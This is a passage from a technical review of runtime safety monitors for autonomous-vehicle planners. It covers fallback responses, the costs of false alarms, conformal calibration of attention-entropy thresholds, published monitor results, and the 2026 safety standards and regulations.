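SPARQ also works as a general check when the car has detected everyone, and it filtered out 96% of the unsafe plans in that case. The scoring assumed that other vehicles stay in their lanes and pedestrians keep the same velocity. SPARQ might therefore reject the path across the junction, since the cyclist rides straight on, but it could miss the danger if the cyclist swerved.

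More recent designs still switch to a replacement but choose it more carefully. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car follows a recovery path only after the path passes a check, and the original planner regains control once one of its proposals passes. If no path passes, the car brakes cautiously, without the same assurance of safety that a checked path has. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a milder fallback that replaces a rejected command with careful lane-following at a lower speed.

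Moller and colleagues place their safeguard outside the planner, on a separate processor, where it treats the planner as a black box. For each path, it checks acceleration, curvature, the rate at which curvature changes, and how fast the car would turn. The curvature limit, for example, is

|κ| ≤ tan(δ_max) / L

where κ is the path's curvature, δ_max the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With a steering angle of 35 degrees and 2.8 metres between the axles, the tightest permissible turn has a radius of 4 metres. The safeguard also computes a cost for leaving the reference path, departing from the target speed or accelerating uncomfortably. A timer raises a fault if no new path arrives within a set interval, because an old path, however good it once was, does not respond to anything that has happened since.

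On an automotive chip, a check took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. On a much faster desktop processor, the average was 0.17 milliseconds but one check took 1.53, so timing was more predictable on the automotive chip.

The team tested the prototype on prerecorded paths, without an obstacle check. When they inserted gaps between paths, the prototype logged a warning, but it had no fallback to take control. The path across the junction is smooth and arrives on time, so the prototype would approve it.

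### The harm of a needless response

Automatic emergency braking shows what a false alarm can do in traffic. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers about 250,000 Daimler lorries that may brake for objects that are not there. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 that involved an alleged injury and one that involved a death. These reports may relate to the fault but do not prove that it caused the crashes. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and reduced speed by 5 miles an hour.

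NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), on an investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars, lists about 25,900 incidents and no crashes or injuries. Needless braking is evidently often harmless, and the danger presumably depends on how hard the vehicle brakes and how closely others follow.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres a second, 15 metres apart, and the front car brakes to a halt at 8 metres per second squared. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide, because the following driver needed a gap of at least 22.5 metres. If the front car slows at only 1 metre per second squared, the gap shrinks by about a metre before the driver reacts. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision when other road users do not behave as the design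 assumes.

Even a smooth stop can leave the car in an unsafe place. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition, but *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that this state is not safe if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted level. On a hard shoulder, the car can usually wait for help. If it stops in its lane, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026).

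| Response | Time before it takes effect | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| More room or a lower speed | About 0.1 s, one planning cycle | A slower trip |
| A substitute plan | About 0.03 s to select one with SPARQ | Lost progress or an awkward manoeuvre |
| Stopping from 36 km/h | 1.3 s with hard braking, 3.3 s with gentle braking | A rear-end collision or a blocked lane |
| A driver taking over | 0.7 to 1.5 s to react | An interruption, and less attention to later alarms |
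| A remote operator taking over | Probably longer than for a driver | Staff time, and a car that may have to wait |

Even a safe substitute plan can limit the car's progress. In the *Centaur* test, the planner lost most of its progress score when it used cautious stock paths. The mobile robot responds by returning to its last safe position, but a car with traffic behind it can rarely do that.

### Why a graded response tolerates a weaker signal

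Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the harm that the response causes if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when

p · B > (1 − p) · C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a failure does 100 units of harm. Stopping hard prevents 90 of them but causes 20 when the alarm is false. Slowing slightly prevents 40 and causes 0.5 when the alarm is false. With these invented values, stopping is worthwhile if more than 18% of alarms are correct, and slowing is worthwhile above 1.2%. Stopping is better than slowing above 28%.

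The next table applies these values to 1,000 time windows, 20 of which lead to a failure. The last two columns give the harm prevented minus the harm caused.

| Monitor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Net benefit of slowing | Net benefit of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good signal | 16 | 49 | 616 | 460 |
| Same signal, four times the false alarms | 16 | 196 | 542 | −2,480 |
| Random alarms in half the windows | 10 | 490 | 155 | −8,900 |
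| Constant alarm | 20 | 980 | 310 | −17,800 |

Quadrupling the false alarms reduces the benefit of slowing down by about an eighth, but it makes a car that stops at alarms far worse than one with no monitor. Even random alarms bring a benefit of 155 when the car slows down, because slowing does little harm and sometimes helps, so a positive benefit doesn't show that the signal is useful. A graded monitor has to outperform a car that always drives a little more slowly, which here has a benefit of 310.

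GameFormer is an example of this tolerance. Zhang and colleagues tried six pairs of thresholds on difficult nuPlan scenes, and the score with reactive traffic stayed between 75.6 and 77.9, compared with 68.8 for the original planner. The exact threshold matters little because a wrong decision about a road user only leaves an earlier prediction in place or causes some unnecessary computation.

A mild response can also make a later, stronger one easier. If the car approaching the junction slows from 10 to 8 metres a second over the second after the plan appears, it is 22.8 metres from the crossing point, instead of 20, when the cyclist visibly fails to brake. Gentle braking would then stop it in 10.7 metres. Even a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react could just stop in time. Without the early slowing, the car would have reached the crossing point at 16 km/h.

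*Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on generative AI systems in operations research, orders such responses by severity. The system faces restrictions on what it may do when a score crosses its threshold, switches to a conservative policy if the breach persists, and needs a human's approval to act if the risk stays high. The time available limits how many of these steps a vehicle can use. The car at the junction could slow on a weak warning and brake when the cyclist fails to stop, but a remote operator could probably help only once the car had stopped.

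## Direction, calibration and false alarms

Before a monitor can trigger even a mild response such as slowing down, an engineer has to decide whether high or low attention entropy is suspicious and where to set the threshold. Published results conflict on the first question, and a suitable threshold depends on the planner, the scene and how the entropy is computed. Dangerous plans are so rare in ordinary driving that even a monitor with a seemingly low false-alarm rate would be wrong almost every time it raised an alarm.

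### High entropy or low entropy

| System | Entropy taken over | Scale | Suspicious side | What counted as trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo planners | Attention to five categories of token | Bits, at most 2.32 | High | Short time to collision |
| Mobile robot | Attention of three heads to the instruction | 0 to 1, then divided by its recent average | High, or no recent dip | Leaving the route |
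| Three camera-based planners | Attribution over the pixels of six cameras | Not normalised | Low (expected) | Planned path that overlaps an obstacle or strays from the human's |
| Centaur | Scores of five directions of travel | Natural logarithms, at most 1.61 | High | Plan with a score of zero |

These results are compatible because each entropy measures something different: the balance among categories of token, focus on the instruction, how much of the view a plan depends on, or agreement among candidate paths. For the Waymo planners, the direction might reverse if entropy were calculated over individual tokens. Relying on a small part of the view may be a weakness, or it may be correct, as when a single braking car determines what the vehicle should do.

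The direction for attribution entropy is less certain than the table suggests. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* reports its correlations with the signs adjusted so that a higher score always means more risk. The nine correlations between the object-count controls and path error are also all positive, including one of 0.002, so the team may have chosen each sign after seeing the data. ThirdEye has no row in the table because none of its scores is an entropy.

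The direction can also vary between scenarios for the same planner. Among 28 Waymo scenarios in which risk varied widely, Benabdelouahad and colleagues found five where the complete planner paid less attention to other road users as risk rose. An alarm could cover both directions by flagging unusually high and unusually low entropy, but it would detect fewer dangerous windows for the same rate of false alarms. Suppose entropy follows a bell curve with the same spread in safe and dangerous windows, and danger raises the average by one standard deviation. An alarm set at the highest 5% of safe values would detect 26% of dangerous windows, compared with 17% if the 5% were split between the two ends.

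A threshold that works for one system may not work for another, even when both apply the same formula to the same number of shares. Centaur and the Waymo study both compute entropy over five shares. Centaur's threshold of 0.8 nats equals 1.15 bits. The complete Waymo planner averages 1.77 bits in calm phases, so an alarm set to sound above 1.15 bits would sound almost constantly.

### More traffic, more entropy

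Entropy can rise because there is more to attend to. Yoon and Lee (2025) measured this effect in air traffic in *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction*. They built a dataset of about 509,000 scenes of aircraft arriving at Incheon airport in South Korea and compared transformers that predict the aircraft's paths two minutes ahead. AgentFormer, an existing model, computes attention between individual points on the paths, while their own model, MAIFormer, computes it between whole aircraft.

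AgentFormer's attention entropy grew steeply with the number of aircraft. MAIFormer's was lower, grew slowly and levelled off, which Yoon and Lee interpret as continued focus on a few key aircraft. They did not normalise the entropy, which rises by one bit with every doubling of the number of aircraft when attention is even. If they computed AgentFormer's entropy over path points, the 20 points per aircraft could add another 4.3 bits, so part of the gap between the models may come from the number of tokens.

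Yoon and Lee consider low entropy desirable because air traffic controllers can more easily interpret attention that is concentrated on a few aircraft. They compared entropy with the amount of traffic but not with prediction error, so their results do not show whether unusual entropy for a given amount of traffic indicates a bad prediction.

Scene size is a confounder because it affects both attention entropy and collision risk. A busy junction has more tokens and more conflicts than an empty road, so entropy could predict collisions without adding any information beyond a vehicle count. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, attribution statistics predicted collisions much better than object counts did, but nobody appears to have made the same comparison for a planner's attention entropy.

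### Normalising and recent history

Dividing entropy by its maximum, log N, removes the effect of scene size only if the planner spreads its attention across more road users as their number grows. The table compares a planner that attends evenly to every road user with one that always attends evenly to only the four most important.

| Road users | Attends to all: entropy (bits) | Attends to all: normalised | Attends to four: entropy (bits) | Attends to four: normalised |
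|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.38 |

Normalising corrects the entropy of the planner that attends to everyone, but it makes the entropy of the planner that attends to four appear to fall as traffic grows, so an alarm on low values would tend to sound in heavy traffic. MAIFormer's levelling curve suggests that real models can behave somewhat like this second planner. An engineer would have to plot entropy against the number of road users in safe driving before deciding whether to normalise.

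Comparing entropy with its recent average, as the mobile robot does, corrects for lasting differences between scenes, but a sudden change of scene can still cause a false alarm. If the number of road users rises from five to ten within the averaging window and attention stays evenly spread across them, entropy rises to 1.43 times its earlier value although nothing is wrong.

A real warning can also fade, even if the danger remains. If entropy jumps and stays high, the average rises to match it and the ratio returns to 1. With a window of ten passes and DrivoR's 110 milliseconds per pass, this takes 1.1 seconds. A longer window makes the warning last longer, but it also mixes more kinds of scene into the average.

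### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

The AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases. A monitor that gives every failure a score of 0.9 and every safe case 0.8 has a perfect AUROC, even though its scores are poor estimates of the probability of failure. A monitor that always outputs the average failure rate is calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5. Choosing between slowing and stopping requires a calibrated probability, because the choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct.

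Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) give an example of poor calibration in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They showed two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos, a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asked whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in the CARLA simulator caused a collision. The aim was to flag 90% of unsafe paths, but a rule that took the models' stated probabilities at face value flagged only 20% with Qwen and 78% with Cosmos.

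A score calibrated on test data can also be badly wrong on the road, because failures are far more common in tests. In the intersection test by Cheng and colleagues, a collision followed within three seconds in 15.3% of frames. Suppose a score correctly indicates a 50% risk there, and the same monitor is then used on roads where one window in 360,000 precedes a failure. If the distribution of scores within safe windows and within dangerous windows stays the same, the score that indicated a 50% risk now corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 65,000.

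### Setting a threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a stated error rate and, unlike ThirdEye's Gamma threshold, does not assume that scores follow a particular curve. To limit false alarms, an engineer would take these steps:

1. Choose an acceptable rate α, such as false alarms in 5% of safe drives.
2. Collect n safe drives that played no part in training the planner or designing the monitor.
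3. Give each drive one score, such as its highest entropy.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Set the threshold at the k-th score and raise an alarm when a new drive exceeds it.

With 99 drives and α at 5%, k is 95. If a new safe drive comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

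The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new drive. With 20 drives, leaving it out would put the threshold at the 19th score instead of the 20th and allow a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of robot failures, leaves out this correction and therefore treats its error level as approximate. With fewer than 19 drives, k exceeds n, and no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

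The same procedure can limit missed failures if the engineer calibrates on failures. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) guarantees this type of limit when detecting specified conditions, using one score per run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead limits false alarms over whole successful robot runs, with a threshold that changes during the run. An engineer can limit either error rate, but the other depends on how well the score separates failures from safe cases.

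Both guarantees assume exchangeability: swapping calibration cases with new ones would not change the probabilities. Drawing both at random from the same pool satisfies this. Both guarantees hold only on average over that pool. A false-alarm rate of 5% could mean no false alarms on motorways and a 20% rate at junctions, if a quarter of the drives involve junctions.

### Separate calibration by type of scene

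Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, addressed this by treating four types of scene separately. They used conformal prediction to draw regions around GameFormer's predicted paths that should contain the road users' true paths with a chosen probability, but they did not build an alarm. Their method allows for correlation between errors at successive moments. The table gives the share of true paths inside the regions and the regions' average size on nuPlan.

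| Scene | Coverage, 90% target | Area | Coverage, 95% target | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,312 m² |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |

Coverage was close to the target overall but slightly below it for lane changes and well above it in normal driving. At the 90% target, the regions at intersections were about seven times as large as those in normal driving, so a single margin would suit neither. But Shu and colleagues do not compare their results with a single calibration for all scenes, so they do not measure the benefit of calibrating each category separately. Their "roundabout" category actually consists of scenes that nuPlan labels as pick-up and drop-off areas.

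Requiring high confidence also leaves little of the predicted path usable. Shu and colleagues estimate the point after which an eight-second predicted path becomes unreliable. At 80% coverage, this point came after 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds in lane changes. At 95% coverage, it came within half a second in every type of scene.

An engineer could calibrate an entropy threshold for each scene type in the same way, using only safe drives of that type. Each threshold would be based on fewer examples, and the vehicle would have to recognise the scene type in time. Shu and colleagues also propose updating the calibration while vehicles drive, using roadside sensors to record what other road users actually do, but they have not tested this.

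### Correlated frames, new places and retraining

Marques and colleagues show how far a conformal monitor can fall short of its target when it is used in conditions that differ from those of its calibration. Their 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated episodes, so neighbouring frames were nearly the same, and the test scenarios were absent from the calibration data. With one threshold calibrated on unsafe frames, the monitor should have missed at most 10% of unsafe paths, but it missed 22.5% with Qwen and 19.5% with Cosmos.

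Marques and colleagues then let the threshold vary by scene, giving more weight to calibration frames that the vision-language model represented similarly. Misses fell to 10.4% and 11.6%, close to the target, but false alarms rose from 28% to 52% of safe frames with Qwen and from 30% to 45% with Cosmos. With Qwen, only a quarter of the flagged paths were unsafe, compared with 16% of all paths in the test. They report that the results are sensitive to the settings that define similarity and acknowledge that correlated frames break the assumption behind the guarantee.

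A remedy for correlated frames is to calibrate on whole drives. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, do this for a planner's estimate of how much room its path leaves around other road users. For each drive session, the score is the planner's largest overestimate:

S = max over planning windows of (predicted clearance − actual clearance)

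A new path receives a certificate if its predicted clearance minus q, the conformal threshold for these scores, is at least zero. Windows in one session may be correlated in any way, because each session contributes only one score. The experiment did not test correlated windows, however, since it used one window from each of 300 nuPlan sessions.

With the error rate set at 10%, q was 1.43 metres and 69% of paths received a certificate. Halving the error rate to 5% raised q to 3.66 metres and lowered the share of certified paths to 41%. Chang and Ahmed got better results with a score that averaged the worst 10% of predicted futures instead of using a single prediction. With the error rate again set at 10%, q fell to 0.03 metres and 87% of paths received a certificate.

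New places can require a different threshold. When each city was calibrated separately using the single prediction, q was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. A vehicle calibrated in Pittsburgh and sent to Singapore could therefore overstate its clearance by more than two metres. Each figure comes from only 50 sessions, and a few large errors caused the high value in Singapore, so Chang and Ahmed do not treat the figures as a ranking of the cities. With the average of the worst predicted futures, q stayed between 0.02 and 0.24 metres.

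The guarantee also requires the whole planning procedure to stay the same after calibration, including how the planner generates candidates, predicts traffic, ranks paths and falls back. Retraining the planner therefore requires a new calibration, as does connecting the alarm to the brakes, because braking changes the scenes that follow. Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving, where they tested only an uncalibrated version of their rule.

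### One real alarm in 18,000

A monitor that checks every one-second window with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 180 false alarms an hour, because an hour contains 3,600 windows. If one window in every 100 hours precedes a failure and the monitor catches 99% of these, it raises about 18,000 false alarms for each correct one.

| False-alarm rate per window | False alarms per hour | Total alarms for each correct one |
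|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 36 | 3,600 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 365 |
| 0.01% | 0.36 | 37 |
| 0.0003% | 0.01 | 2 |

To limit false alarms to one per 100 hours, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 3 per million windows. Even then, about half of its alarms would be false. False alarms tend to come in runs, so there could be far fewer separate interruptions than flagged windows, but the vehicle would spend just as much time responding.

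The table uses a detection rate of 99% at every threshold, which is generous because detection falls as the threshold becomes stricter. CATPlan's best AUROC was 0.922, for VAD on nuScenes. If the scores of safe and dangerous windows followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC would detect about 64% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and fewer than 1% at a rate of 3 in a million.

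Calibrating by drive makes the requirement easier to state. If drives last half an hour, one false alarm per 100 hours means a false alarm in one in 200 safe drives. Conformal prediction could guarantee that rate with 199 calibration drives, but the threshold would be the highest score in any of them. A single odd moment in one drive could then set the threshold so high that the monitor would almost never raise an alarm.

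### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Requiring several alarms in a row removes brief false alarms, but successive windows resemble each other, so a false alarm can persist. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next window, the rate of three in a row is 3.2%, or 115 an hour. If false alarms were independent, the rate would be one in 8,000, or about one every two hours. Requiring three in a row also delays a correct alarm by two seconds.

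Cheng and colleagues measured the effect with FusionMonitor, a small network they trained to predict collisions from the messages passed between Apollo's modules. It processes 20 frames a second, so waiting for three frames adds only a tenth of a second. The table shows the number of runs with an alarm, calculated from the published precision and detection rates. The false-alarm targets apply to single frames.

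| Alarm rule | Motorway: collisions detected (of 25) | Motorway: safe runs flagged (of 50) | Intersection: collisions detected (of 99) | Intersection: safe runs flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% target, one frame | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| 5% target, three frames | 25 | 39 | 91 | 18 |
| 1% target, one frame | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |
| 1% target, three frames | 16 | 19 | 55 | 2 |

At the 5% setting, requiring three frames before raising an alarm prevented false alarms in eight safe runs at the intersection but missed seven more collisions. On the motorway it made little difference, and more than three quarters of the safe runs still had an alarm. Switching the threshold to the 1% setting reduced false alarms more than requiring three frames did, but it also missed more collisions.

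FusionMonitor's warnings came a median of 4.2 seconds before motorway collisions, but frames counted as unsafe only in the last three seconds. In at least half of the detected collisions, the first warning therefore fell on a frame that counted as safe. Since the monitor also flagged most safe runs, some of these early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision.

### Combining signals

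Suppose two monitors each detect 80% of dangerous windows and flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to flag a window cuts false alarms from 180 to 9 an hour but lowers detection to 64%. Accepting an alarm from either raises detection to 96% and false alarms to 351 an hour. Five such monitors would have to agree to get below 3 false alarms per million windows, and together they would detect only 33% of dangerous windows. Real monitors would do worse if busy scenes set them all off at once.

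A trained network can weigh the signals instead of applying a fixed rule. FusionMonitor combines messages about detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the vehicle's planned path and the control commands. At the 5% setting, it flagged 49% of unsafe frames on the motorway and 65% at the intersection, while time to collision flagged none on the motorway and 35% at the intersection. Time to collision appeared to detect every collision at the intersection when a single flagged frame counted as a detection, but only because it raised an alarm in all 132 runs.

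Most of FusionMonitor's performance came from the obstacle data. With those alone, its AUROC was 0.719 on the motorway and 0.905 at the intersection, compared with 0.774 and 0.918 with all four sources. Adding the predicted paths to the obstacle data slightly lowered the AUROC at the intersection. Using five successive frames instead of one raised the motorway AUROC from 0.725 to 0.774, about as much as adding the other three sources. FusionMonitor takes 2.5 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough to run while driving, but every added signal needs to improve on the obstacle data, and attention entropy has not been tested for this.

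### Updating a monitor from its own errors

EvoEye, the full system that Cheng and colleagues built around FusionMonitor, searches for driving situations where the monitor predicts collision risk poorly. For each simulated run, it computes the average gap between the predicted risk and the correct answer, which is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. It tends to create more runs like them when errors are large or vary sharply between similar runs, and to sample at random otherwise. It retrains the monitor after every 20 new runs.

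The table compares FusionMonitor before and after six hours of this search. The actual false-alarm rates were calculated from the published precision and detection rates, so they are approximate.

| | Motorway: before | Motorway: after | Intersection: before | Intersection: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.918 | 0.943 |
| Unsafe frames detected, 5% target | 48.9% | 56.4% | 64.8% | 75.0% |
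| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Unsafe frames detected, 1% target | 25.0% | 32.3% | 25.2% | 48.4% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The search improved the ranking both on the motorway and at the intersection. Six hours of randomly chosen runs improved it less at the intersection and lowered the motorway AUROC to 0.735, so the choice of examples mattered. The updated monitor detected 31% of the unsafe motorway frames that the original had missed at the 5% setting, and 48% of those at the intersection.

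At the intersection, part of the gain came from a higher false-alarm rate. At the 1% target, detection nearly doubled, but the actual false-alarm rate more than doubled. Cheng and colleagues chose each threshold on a separate validation set, but the false-alarm rates still missed their targets. The motorway validation set contained only 25 runs. The runs that EvoEye collects could not replace a validation set, because it selects difficult runs, which do not represent ordinary driving.

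A monitor also needs enough adjustable parts to learn from new examples. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same treatment to their reconstruction-based monitor, its AUROC stayed at about 0.58 on the motorway and rose only from 0.714 to 0.722 at the intersection. An alarm with a single entropy threshold has even less to adjust. New examples could move the threshold, but the alarm still could not distinguish cases with the same entropy.

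## What a monitor would have to show before deployment

Even a well-calibrated alarm can leave a vehicle no safer. Before relying on an attention-entropy monitor, a manufacturer would have to show that the vehicle with the monitor and its response causes less harm than the same vehicle without them. Counting only collisions, the comparison is

collisions with the monitor = F − F·d·s + A·c

F is the number of collisions the planner would cause in 1,000 hours, d is the share of those collisions for which the alarm comes in time, and s is the share of collisions with a timely alarm that the response prevents. A is the number of false alarms in 1,000 hours, and c is the probability that responding to a false alarm causes a collision.

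Suppose planner failures would cause 10 collisions in 1,000 hours of driving without a monitor. The monitor detects 60% of these failures, and the vehicle's response prevents a collision in 70% of the detected cases. The monitor also raises one false alarm an hour, and one in 1,000 false alarms causes a collision. It therefore prevents 4.2 collisions and causes 1, which reduces the total to 6.8. If an engineer loosens the threshold so that detection rises to 80% but false alarms rise to ten an hour, the monitor prevents 5.6 collisions and causes 10, which raises the total to 14.4. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds. It doesn't measure how often the response prevents a collision or how often a false alarm causes one, because both depend on what the vehicle does after an alarm.

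A monitor with a good AUROC can still miss many dangerous episodes or raise frequent false alarms. RiskMonitor-G, the later version of a monitor that Xiong and colleagues built for camera-based planners, had an AUROC of about 0.90 on all four planners. The team then joined consecutive flagged frames into single alarms and counted how many dangerous episodes (stretches in which the planned path came within a metre of another road user) the monitor detected. With one false alarm every two minutes, it detected only 34% to 54% of them. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%.

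The AUROC also did not reliably predict which monitor would prevent more collisions when connected to the brakes. In the NeuroNCAP simulator, the team compared RiskMonitor-G with RiskMonitor-T, which uses only the planner's tokens, and with a simple rule that brakes if the planned path overlaps the path the planner predicts for another road user.

| Brakes triggered by | AUROC | Collisions: stationary obstacle | Collisions: head-on | Collisions: from the side | Average |
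|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Overlap rule | 0.80 | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.78 | 6.0% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 26.5% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.87 | 0.6% | 55.6% | 14.8% | 23.7% |

RiskMonitor-T ranked cases no better than the rule, but it led to fewer collisions because it worked much better against vehicles approaching head-on. RiskMonitor-G had the highest AUROC but did worse than RiskMonitor-T in head-on scenes. The rule achieved about three quarters of RiskMonitor-G's improvement, so an engineer should compare any new monitor with a simple rule as well as with no monitor. The table does not include the harm from needless braking. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that their monitor is ready for the road.

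### What the standards cover

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes the second kind as risks from functional insufficiencies, which may appear when a vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. The paper adds that, to comply with ISO 21448, a highly automated vehicle needs to monitor itself and its surroundings and trigger a fallback when the design conditions no longer hold.

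ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe.

An attention-entropy monitor would raise questions under all four standards. If a memory fault froze the entropy at its last value, the monitor would have malfunctioned, which ISO 26262 covers. If the planner confidently chose a bad path and the entropy stayed normal, every component would be working as designed, and the hazard would fall under ISO 21448. If a new training run shifted the entropy, ISO/PAS 8800 would apply. The safety case would have to explain why the monitor is worth having despite these weaknesses.

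It is less clear whether the standards mention internal signals such as attention weights. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, builds on all four standards and lists monitoring among the measures that safety requirements may call for, but it mentions no signals from inside a driving model. That is only indirect evidence about the standards. Even if they did mention such signals, that would not prove that a particular signal works.

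### The rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, governments added identical rules to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, expected them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date of about a month after adoption.

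Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. They must show that their test methods, including simulators, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with a competent human driver. After deployment, they must monitor and report the system's performance, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

These rules contain few fixed tests. In a meeting report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass marks. A manufacturer would therefore have to argue in the safety case that an attention monitor reduces risk, rather than simply submit it for a standard test. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance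 and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver and does not presume that any one approach is better.

An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including through fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems. An alarm that triggers a fallback would belong in that description. The amendment would also require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulator.

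Neither news report mentions signals from inside a neural network, though short reports would probably omit such a detail. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the regulation as technology-neutral and performance-based, so a requirement to use or avoid attention weights would be surprising.

National and regional rules take a similar approach. The recitals of the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, call for a safety management system, criteria for judging simulation results and reports on vehicles in use. China had finished drafting a mandatory national standard by June 2026 and was in the process of approving it, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving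 systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese standard will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may prompt a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not depend on a human within their operating conditions.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* also emphasises that the global regulation relies on a safety case rather than a single performance figure. For an October 2026 meeting of the UN drafting group, the US regulator NHTSA submitted a paper that lists possible chapters on safety cases, testing methods and continuous monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

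### NVIDIA's Halos SAFE

Halos SAFE is NVIDIA's proposal for collecting the evidence that a safety case needs. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* describes it as a set of tools and procedures that combines simulation, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. It is neither a certification nor a guarantee of safety. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the approach because it sells simulation tools used in it. The document by Topan and colleagues appears to describe the same framework under an earlier name.

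The right test for a monitor depends on the claim being tested. To count needless braking, engineers can replay recorded sensor data, because a braking command in a harmless scene is evidence of a fault whatever happens next. To test whether a vehicle avoids collisions, they need a closed-loop simulator. A manufacturer could therefore measure a monitor's false alarms on recordings, which takes fewer resources, and reserve simulation for testing its response.

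Topan and colleagues also give example targets. One is at most one needless high-speed emergency stop per 10,000 hours. If every false alarm led to an emergency stop, a monitor with a false alarm every 100 hours would miss that target by a factor of 100. Another is at most one serious conflict at an intersection per 20,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without an error, though engineers can select the parts of the recordings that contain intersections. The hours must also match where customers drive, since motorway driving provides no evidence about intersections.

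Reducing total collisions may not be enough either. Topan and colleagues warn of "risk transfer", in which the overall rate is acceptable but one group bears too much of the risk. Their example, from a book by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, is a hypothetical vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. An attention monitor that made a car brake more often could protect pedestrians while putting motorcyclists behind it at greater risk.

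### Separating the monitor from the planner

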